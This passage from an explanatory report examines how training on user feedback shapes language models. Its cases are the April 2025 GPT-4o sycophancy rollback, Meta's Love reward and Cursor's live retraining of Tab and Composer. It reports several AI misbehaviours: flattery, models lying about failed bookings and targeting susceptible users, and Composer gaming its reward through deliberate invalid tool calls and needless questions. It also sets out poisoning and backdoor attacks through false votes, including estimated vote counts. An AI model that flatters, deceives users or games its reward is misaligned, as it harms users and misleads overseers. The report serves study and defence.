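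A strict filter also cannot supply information that the user lacks. In a second set of tasks, customers could not see whether the model had done what they asked. The judge classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures that customers had thanked the model for.

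## ChatGPT in April 2025: thumbs-up data and a flattering model

Sincere thanks misled the model in Kongsilp's simulation. OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, with no attacker involved. After an update, GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, became noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users or flattered them even when they were wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. One likely cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

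### How a new reward can outweigh an old one

OpenAI trains each update in two steps. The model first learns to imitate good answers from people and other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, OpenAI rates them with several reward signals, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets.

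The simplest way to combine two signals is a weighted sum:

reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × thumbs signal

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and a frank answer scores 0.80 on the main signal and 0.40 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.74 and 0.80. These numbers are illustrative because OpenAI's accounts don't include its weights or formula.

| Weight on thumbs (w) | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Answer with the higher reward |
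|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.800 | 0.740 | Frank |
| 10% | 0.760 | 0.746 | Frank |
| 20% | 0.720 | 0.752 | Flattering |

The flattering answer overtakes the frank one when thumbs data gets a weight of about 13%. In general, if the frank answer leads by a on the main signal and the flattering one leads by b on thumbs, the flattering answer wins once the weight on thumbs, w, exceeds a/(a + b). A modest weight is therefore enough when the two answers score almost equally on the main signal but far apart on thumbs.

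OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT combined changes involving user feedback, the chatbot's memory of its users and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment and said only that each change may have contributed.

OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), on April 29 and blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI also wrote that it already used thumbs votes to shape its models, so the new element may have been the separate reward rather than the votes themselves. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI's teams traced the problem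 to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. That supports OpenAI's explanation, but neither OpenAI nor the reporters describe a test that removed the thumbs reward and kept the other changes.

Meta ran a cleaner comparison on its own chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight on a "Love" reward, which predicted whether a user would react to a reply with a heart. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each reward applied to its own set of prompts, so answers were not scored by a weighted sum of all three.

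| Weight on Love | Heart reactions in an A/B test | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 9.7% gain is uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 19%, but the 28% gain is solid. Users often put a heart on a friendly goodbye, and the version that gave the Love reward the most weight began saying goodbye in the middle of conversations, a clear case of reward hacking. Han and colleagues suggest counting the Love reward only when an answer already scores high on helpfulness. This would prevent popularity from making up for low helpfulness, which can happen when the two scores are added.

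### Release and rollback

- **April 24–25:** OpenAI began the release on a Thursday and completed it on the Friday.
- **April 26–27:** Staff monitored early use while users complained publicly about excessive praise. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads along with each conversation.
- **April 28:** OpenAI began a full return to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.
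- **April 29:** By late Tuesday all users had the older version, as Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported.

The new prompt reduced the problem quickly but could not remove it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that system prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does.

The rollback was also incomplete. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version that OpenAI restored. The company did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. An operator that has trained on user feedback through several releases may have no unaffected version to restore. A company that releases several versions a day, as Cursor does, also cannot watch each one for two days before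 releasing the next.

### Why the checks passed the update

Before release, OpenAI tested the model's maths, coding, chat and personality on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of these tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and some of its researchers were studying related problems, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users.

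OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users and looked at their votes, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the chatbot. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. These measures resembled the new training reward, so flattery could raise both. Users may also like a compliment in a single reply but find compliments annoying after a week, and OpenAI admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves over time.

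In Meta's experiment, the Love model predicted users' approval well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real heart reactions. But Han and colleagues found it poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and they recommend using it to approve releases only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

OpenAI wrote that some of its expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was, but both can be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later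 called this the wrong decision.

### Biased votes and false votes

Feedback poisoning requires a sender who wants to change the model. A ChatGPT user who gives a compliment a thumbs-up usually just likes the compliment. For any answer, one can write

average vote = quality + shared bias + random error

The random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n independent votes, but the shared bias stays the same. Deleting fake accounts or capping each user's votes doesn't remove the bias either. If most users reward flattery, the user-level filters that Ju and colleagues tested could even strengthen the bias by removing the people who vote flattery down. To correct the bias, an operator needs a signal that doesn't depend on approval, such as a direct penalty for flattery, though that penalty would not counter a planted falsehood written in a neutral tone.

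Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate how training magnifies such a bias. They assume an idealised form of reinforcement learning that raises the reward r while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point, with β as the strength of the push. On a prompt that contains a false belief, training then multiplies the odds that the model agrees by

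m₁ / m₀

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. Suppose the model agrees 20% of the time, agreement always earns 0.5 more reward, and β is 2. The odds rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7, and the model now agrees 40% of the time. The smallest penalty on agreement that prevents any increase is (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀), which here is 0.5.

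To see how common the bias is, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and, for each one, generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT users do, because the rater may share the mistake in the question.

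Votes on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, suggest a similar bias. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude could distort a user's beliefs or make the user's moral judgements and personal decisions for them. Among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for this got thumbs-up votes at a higher rate than usual. The study mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself, and people who vote may differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some users may want to defer to the chatbot.

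A test that measures approval can miss both bias and poisoning. Bias raises approval, so it looks like an improvement. Poisoning may change too few answers to have a noticeable effect. If attackers spoil the answers to one question in 10,000, and approval of those answers falls from 80% to zero, overall approval falls by 0.008 percentage points. When attackers deliberately misuse votes on chatbot answers, approval may not fall at all if readers cannot tell that the resulting answers are false.

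### Models that single out susceptible users

About five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulations to test how training on approval could affect a model's behavior. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, they trained the model to make conversations with especially good feedback more likely and those with especially bad feedback less likely, then used the updated model in the next round.

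The four settings were therapy-like conversations, travel and other bookings, advice on risky actions, and political questions. When every simulated user gave feedback that the model could exploit, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users reacted badly to hearing about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

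For the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some users susceptible, meaning that they approved when the model encouraged something harmful, such as drug use. Each user came with a short background, which for susceptible users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It could earn the highest total reward only by treating the two groups differently. The result held even when the backgrounds did not mention gullibility.

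This model scored no differently from the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data to the training improved benchmark scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. Having an AI judge remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking.

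Williams and colleagues used simulated users and wrote the susceptible ones themselves, so their experiment shows that such targeting can arise, but not how often it does. They list malicious voting and a liking for validation as separate reasons for bad feedback. The public noticed GPT-4o's flattery within two days because it was so widespread. A model that flattered only one user in 50 would have drawn far fewer complaints.

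### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. It did not promise to stop training on votes. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose reaction appears in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

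For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, which OpenAI called preliminary, sycophancy was 69% lower among free users and 75% lower among paying ones. OpenAI still uses signals from users, such as which responses they prefer and when they switch models, to continuously train the router that chooses between GPT-5's fast and slower models.

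A commentary on the release, *GPT-5s Are Alive*, accepts that the change was a large improvement but raises the concern that penalising visible flattery will eventually teach models to flatter in ways people don't notice. Williams and colleagues' booking experiment gives that concern some support. The change also displeased some users, who found GPT-5 colder, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. They report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

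OpenAI has since added tests that do not rely on approval. Its October 2025 *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced an evaluation of emotional reliance on the chatbot. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took recent user conversations without identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and automatically labelled the results for safety-relevant behaviour. This method includes situations that the designers of a fixed test would not have thought of, but the labels still cover only predefined behaviour. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used the same method to estimate rates of disallowed content, which is a different problem from flattery.

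Outside researchers have also found progress. A study involving the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The non-profit laboratory Transluce found the later GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o.

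## Cursor: a coding assistant retrained on its users' reactions several times a day

Programmers who use Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, give feedback whenever they accept the code it suggests or carry on typing. They don't have to press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, as ChatGPT's users do. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company behind Cursor uses this feedback to retrain its code-completion model throughout the day, while most other providers release a new model every few months. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build that November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

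### When to show a suggestion

Cursor calls its completion feature Tab. Each time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, the Tab model tries to predict the next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. It also has to learn when to show nothing, because unwanted suggestions break concentration and the code sometimes doesn't indicate what the programmer will do next.

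One solution is a second model that predicts whether the programmer will accept a suggestion and hides it if acceptance is unlikely. Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and the programmer's reaction to the previous suggestion, and showed nothing when the score was below 15%. Jain's best guess is that the score estimates the chance of acceptance. Cursor wanted to use what the Tab model had already learned about code, so it trained that model to hold back weak suggestions itself.

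In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is positive only if p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. To set a different threshold t, Cursor could give a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection.

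The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code where the model can suggest more. Size matters because a closing bracket is much easier to get right than a ten-line function. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that a heavy focus on acceptance rates could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub therefore began to optimise Copilot for the number of characters that programmers accept and keep, among other measures.

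### Learning from the current model's suggestions

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, which adjusts the model's weights θ to raise its average reward J(θ). Let s be the state of the programmer's code, a the model's action (a particular suggestion or none), and π(a | s, θ) the probability that the model chooses a. The direction in which J rises fastest is

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

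where R is the reward and E is the average over the states that occur and the actions that the model chooses in them. In words, the algorithm takes each action, works out which change to the weights would make it more likely, multiplies that change by the reward, and averages the results. An accepted suggestion thus pushes the weights towards repeating it, and a rejected one pushes them away. Cursor doesn't need a model of its users for this, only a record of what it showed and how they reacted.

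Like the bandit algorithms for news, the model has to explore. Suppose it has a single decision to make, showing one suggestion with probability π or staying silent. The average push towards showing it is then proportional to

π(1 − π)(p − 0.25)

At π = 1% this is about 25 times weaker than at π = 50%. A model that has nearly stopped making a suggestion is therefore slow to start making it again, even if a new version of a library now requires it and programmers would welcome it.

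The gradient formula also averages over the current model's own choices, so Cursor needs "on-policy" data. Suppose the old model suggested a loop 90% of the time and a library call 10% of the time, while the updated model suggests each half the time. The old log contains too many reactions to loops. Engineers could correct this by counting each reaction to a library call five times, but that would also amplify the random variation in those few reactions. No correction can supply reactions to suggestions the old model never made.

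Cursor instead sends each new version to users and collects fresh reactions. In September 2025, releasing a version and gathering the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 rounds a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer bad ones to ignore. These are the company's own figures, and Jain does not separate the effect of live training from other differences between the two models.

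### From completing code to carrying out requests

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, an agent that takes a written request, reads and edits files, and runs commands. Most of Composer's training happens in simulation. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model attempts each task several times in a copy of the Cursor environment, and training favours the better attempts. Fireworks runs the model during this training, and its Dmytro Dzhulgakov says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a training step takes 5 to 15 minutes.

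Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is far easier to simulate than the person using it. A command to delete a file does the same thing in a simulation as on a real machine. But simulating a user requires a model of what people mean by a vague request and how they react to the result, and that model will have errors. Real requests leave a lot unsaid. In CursorBench, Cursor's internal test based on its engineers' real sessions, the median task description is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks, even though the CursorBench tasks require far larger changes to the code. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says that models also sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks there that they don't use in production.

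For live training, Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs tests, including CursorBench, and releases the new version if it finds no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours. The reward is noisy even with on-policy data (data from the version being trained), so each update needs a large batch.

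The tests can only catch problems they measure, as OpenAI found with flattery. They also have to stay out of the training data. According to the technical report, CursorBench avoided that problem completely because its tasks came from private sessions. Four months later, Cursor disclosed in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an earlier snapshot of its code had accidentally entered that model's training data and given the model an advantage on CursorBench.

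Cursor used A/B tests to measure what live training did for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Latency (time users wait) | −10.3% |

These are also the company's own figures, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. Cursor builds the training reward from users' responses, so the first two measures may resemble that reward, as the measures in OpenAI's A/B test did. An edit can also stay in place because nobody has checked it.

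Cursor has since trained larger models with SpaceX's AI division, and neither the Grok 4.5 announcement nor Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* mentions retraining every few hours. But Grok 4.5's training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data on how developers work with code and agents. Users' behaviour can therefore affect Cursor's models outside the live loop too.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

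To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a "tool call" in a set format. At first, Cursor discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to write an invalid call deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and treating them as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how the company noticed the problem.

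In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it had not written. A question is the right response to an ambiguous request, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking never became the worse choice. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward function.

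Both tricks let Composer avoid a negative reward on a hard task, just as Tab can by showing nothing. Cursor gave silence a reward of 0 so that Tab would show nothing rather than a weak suggestion. Discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0, because either way it adds nothing to the gradient. But Composer's tricks left the user without the code they had asked for.

### Do real users expose cheating?

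Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, since it can exploit a mistake anywhere from data collection to the reward formula. But they argue that cheating is harder to sustain than in a simulation, where it just earns a higher score. Real users are trying to get work done and react badly when the model fails, so each attempted hack serves as a bug report. Kuaishou's team likewise expected less reward hacking when training on real viewers' feedback than when training with a reward model.

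The argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, and reward hacking occurs when it doesn't. The broken tool calls presumably annoyed users, but Cursor had discarded those examples, so the annoyance could not correct the model. Cursor says it found the needless questions through its own monitoring rather than users' complaints.

Monitoring can also catch cheating in a simulation. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one task, the model recovered a deleted function's signature, the line that defines its inputs and outputs, from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct an outside company's programming interface. Cursor found both workarounds with AI-based monitoring tools, without help from users.

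GitHub's experience gives Cursor's argument some support, because it shows that real users' comments can expose a bad reward even while their acceptances keep it high. Programmers had accepted short suggestions more often, so the acceptance rate could not reveal that the results didn't meet their needs. Programmers told GitHub about the problem, and GitHub changed its measures.

Users are also poor judges of faults that appear later. Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security hole may go unnoticed for months. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because people will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should expose unfinished work more reliably, but code with a hidden flaw will still earn the same reward as sound code. Live feedback therefore makes it harder for a model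 to keep cheating in ways that users notice quickly, provided their reactions reach the training data.

### What false acceptances could do

Neither post reports an outside attack. But a software vendor might want Tab to suggest its library, and a criminal might want it to suggest a malicious package. The simplified reward gives a rough idea of what either would have to do.

As an illustration, suppose honest programmers accept a suggestion 10% of the time, so the model learns not to show it. If a share f of its viewers always accept it, the suggestion reaches the threshold when

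0.10(1 − f) + f = 0.25

which gives f = 0.15/0.90, or about 17%. Each honest view lowers the total reward by 0.15 on average and each false acceptance raises it by 0.75, so one false acceptance cancels out five honest views. False rejections can do similar damage. A suggestion that honest programmers accept 30% of the time falls to the threshold if about 17% of its viewers always reject it.

Tab's large volume protects common suggestions. At 400 million requests a day, each cycle covers 25 to 33 million requests on average. An attacker would need 200,000 false acceptances for a suggestion that honest users see a million times in a cycle, but only ten for one about an obscure library that they see 50 times. The attacker would have to keep this up, because honest users' rejections would push the suggestion out again once the false acceptances stopped. For the obscure library, that means 120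 to 160 false acceptances a day, which a few accounts could supply unless Cursor limited how much each account counts.

These numbers understate how hard a real attack would be. A policy gradient can strengthen only suggestions that the model already makes occasionally, so the attacker would first have to write code that gets the model to make the one they want. The attacker's projects would also have to resemble the victims' code. Otherwise the model could learn to make the suggestion only in the attacker's projects, much as Williams and colleagues' model learned to treat susceptible users differently from everyone else.

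An attacker might not need to write much code if they could falsify the reports of users' reactions. Cursor's software begins turning the user's actions into a training signal on the user's own computer. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open re-creation of the Tab loop in which the editor plugin reports an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection when the user makes another edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who stops to think for longer therefore also counts as rejecting the suggestion. Anyone who can modify such a plugin could make it send false reports, so the server would have to check reports against other evidence.

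If Cursor counted only paying users' reactions, an attacker would have to buy a subscription for each fake account. That would deter an attacker who needs thousands of accounts, but probably not one who needs ten. Cursor can train on editor actions only when a user has Privacy Mode off, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. For teams, Privacy Mode is on by default and administrators can prevent members from changing it, according to *Privacy and data*. Employees on company teams, whose accounts are probably harder to fake, are therefore less likely to contribute. This leaves less honest feedback, and the code it covers may differ from what companies write.

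Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. If such a version used Tab's simplified reward, five people in an organisation of 30 programmers could bring the suggestion with 10% honest acceptance up to the threshold. An outsider would have to take over employees' accounts or bribe staff, and the damage would stay within that organisation. A version for a niche such as blockchain contracts would be more exposed, because it would have few users and anyone could become one. Cursor could wait for reactions from many separate accounts before changing such a model, but the model would then adapt more slowly to the unusual code it was meant to handle.

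GitHub trained the model behind Copilot's next-edit suggestions with reinforcement learning, using an automated grader to judge its output. Outsiders cannot influence this kind of grader by accepting suggestions, but it can reward only the qualities its designers knew how to test.

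## Votes on chatbot answers as a way to plant false claims

A false acceptance in Cursor can only reinforce code that the model already sometimes suggests. Votes on a chatbot's answers have the same limit, because users can judge the answers but not edit them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) lists two further reasons why developers have considered such votes low-risk. One user's false votes should hardly count among those of many other users, and preference tuning supposedly changes a model's tone and style but not its knowledge.

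Hillel and colleagues tested an attack by someone with no special access. The attacker chooses the prompts and votes on the answers, but the model writes every answer. The researchers tried to teach models that an invented animal called a wag exists, that fake financial news was true (for example, that the S&P 500 share index had fallen 9% in a day), and that code should contact a financial website without checking its security certificate.

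### Why the answer must be possible but not certain

Before anyone can vote for a false claim, the model has to make it. If the attacker asks about wags, the model will usually reply that it has no information about such an animal, so there is no false claim to upvote. If the attacker orders the model to repeat the claim, training on a thumbs-up barely changes the model, because it was already certain to give that answer to that prompt.

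Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability π and the true one otherwise. The attacker gets a false answer to approve in a share π of attempts. Each approval raises the odds of that answer by an amount that depends on the room left for it to grow, 1 − π. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to

π(1 − π)

which is the factor that also slows Cursor's Tab model when it has nearly stopped making a suggestion. It is largest at 50% and close to zero when either answer is almost certain. Voting down the true answer whenever it appears adds the same push again.

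The researchers wrote prompts that made the model about equally likely to produce a true or a false statement. In separate checks, GPT-5 produced the false statement in 43% of trials, Qwen 2.5-7B in 47% and Zephyr-7B in 68%. An attacker could therefore get false statements to vote for even from a strong commercial model, although the researchers did not train GPT-5 on such votes.

The attacker also needs the effect to carry over to ordinary conversations, where nobody uses these contrived prompts. One version of the attack included the question that ordinary users would ask, so that training would link the false answer to it.

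### Two ways to train on votes

Hillel and colleagues used two methods of preference tuning. Both compare the model in training, π_θ, with a frozen copy of it from before training, π_ref. For a prompt x and an answer y, let

r(x, y) = log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

This is zero at the start and becomes positive once training has made the answer more likely.

Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation (KTO) learns from single votes. With f = 1 for a thumbs-up and f = −1 for a thumbs-down, it minimises the average of

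1 − σ(f β [r(x, y) − z₀(x)])

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, β sets how strongly a given change in r counts, and z₀ measures how far the model's overall answers to the prompt have moved from the frozen copy's. Training lowers this loss by making liked answers more likely and disliked ones less likely.

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) needs pairs, each with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l to the same prompt. It minimises the average of

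−log σ(β [r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)])

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' values of r. If the preferred answer's probability falls from 1% to 0.5% and the rejected answer's falls from 10% to 1%, the values of r are −0.69 and −2.30. The gap has grown from 0 to 1.61, so the loss has fallen, even though the model now gives the preferred answer half as often.

Thumbs votes suit KTO because a user normally sees one answer at a time. DPO suits interfaces where users see two answers and choose the better one.

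### Choosing a false statement and writing one

Most of the experiments used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 examples. Of these, 200 were poisoned to reward the false answer or penalise the true one. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of ratings by AI models. A script assembled the poisoned examples to imitate the log an attacker would leave, so nobody cast real votes.

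The researchers then dropped the contrived prompts and asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement. The table shows how often it chose the false one.

| False claim | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, contrived prompt alone | 5% | 51% |
| Invented animal, with the ordinary question added | 5% | 65% |
| Fake financial news | 34% | 81% |

In the corresponding test for code, the model chose the insecure version 53% of the time. Its scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so an operator who checked only general ability would have missed the attack.

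A model guessing between two options would choose the false one half the time, so the 51% and 53% results may mean only that the model had lost its preference for the right answer. The 65% and 81% results are better evidence that it had come to favour the false claim.

However, the attack mostly failed on open questions, which are what people usually ask a chatbot. The researchers tried training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, with up to 40% of them poisoned. When they asked what a wag was, or about the financial news, the model answered as it had before training. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples among 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time, but an attacker would have to supply half of all the feedback to achieve this.

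Insecure code was much easier to plant. With only 200 poisoned examples, the model left out the certificate check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make it contradict what it has learned. Programmers sometimes switch the check off, so the model's earlier training data probably included ordinary code that does this.

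In a further experiment, the researchers inserted the false claims directly into the training data as approved answers to ordinary questions. With the same 10% share of poisoned examples, the model then chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice trials and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers. Preference tuning can therefore change what a model presents as fact as well as its style. But an outsider who can only vote needs what the model learns from contrived prompts to carry over to normal ones, and in these experiments it carried over poorly.

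The attack was also much weaker under DPO. With the same 2,000 examples, the researchers report 11% for multiple-choice questions about the invented animal and 5% for open-ended answers. They don't make clear whether the 11% is a rate or an increase over the original model. They call the effects "comparable to KTO", but under either reading the DPO figures are far below KTO's 51% and 65%. The attack therefore isn't limited to KTO, but these results don't show that DPO is equally vulnerable.

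*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found something similar when 10% of the DPO pairs were poisoned with a negative attitude towards AI. The models learned to rate the poisoned answers above the rejected ones, but this only partly affected the answers they wrote. One possible explanation in the paper is that DPO rewards widening the gap in probability between two answers rather than making the poisoned one more probable, as in the example above.

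Hillel and colleagues trained only freely available models on the poisoned votes, and they acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not examine. The votes were the only training signal in their experiments, whereas OpenAI's April 2025 update combined thumbs-up and thumbs-down data with other rewards, including some for correctness. Those correctness rewards would presumably work against a plain falsehood, but they would do less against insecure code that runs as intended.

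### Why the number of false votes may matter more than their share

In the multiple-choice test on fake financial news, 100 poisoned examples were enough for a statistically significant effect. The most worrying result came when the researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 clean ones. Although only about 1% of the data was poisoned, the model still chose the false statement 73% of the time, compared with 34% before training.

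Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while feedback on other subjects pushes it in unrelated directions and so does not cancel them. If training uses every example once and gives each the same weight, then roughly

push towards the claim ∝ false votes − honest votes on the same point

and the amount of other feedback drops out. A hundred false votes then have about the same effect among 1,000 unrelated votes as among 10,000.

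By this reasoning, honest votes protect a model only when they concern the same claim as the attack. UltraFeedback covers general requests, so presumably few, if any, of its ratings contradicted the fake news. The 73% result therefore shows that unrelated feedback does not weaken an attack, but not how much honest votes on the same news would. A widely discussed event would attract many such votes, but an obscure company or a little-used programming library would attract few, so an attacker would meet little resistance there.

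The share of poisoned examples does matter if the operator trains on a random sample of fixed size. A sample of 2,000 from those 10,100 examples would contain about 20 poisoned ones. But it would also leave out four-fifths of the honest votes on every subject, including subjects with only a few.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the text. The documents were meant to teach the models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger phrase, which in this case was writing gibberish. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model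 size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

They then used fine-tuning, the later training on example conversations, to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

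These results make the dilution argument look weak, but an attacker who votes faces obstacles that Souly and colleagues' attacker does not:

- The pretraining attacker writes the poisoned text, whereas a voter has to get the model to write it.
- A made-up trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text, so nothing in the clean text contradicts the backdoor. A false claim about a real company competes with what the model has already read and with honest votes.
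- Anyone can put documents on the public web, but an operator can limit how many votes it accepts from one account.

Pretraining also comes first, so later training may undo the effects of poisoned data. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data, a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German, gradually weakened. They did not show that their backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. An operator that regularly retrains on votes would also add new honest feedback after an attack, but by the same argument, that feedback would help only if some of it concerned the planted claim.

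*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis which found that an attacker may need to add a large number of preferences to a fixed dataset to mislead a model. The number of false votes needed probably depends on the claim, the training method and what other users have said about the subject.

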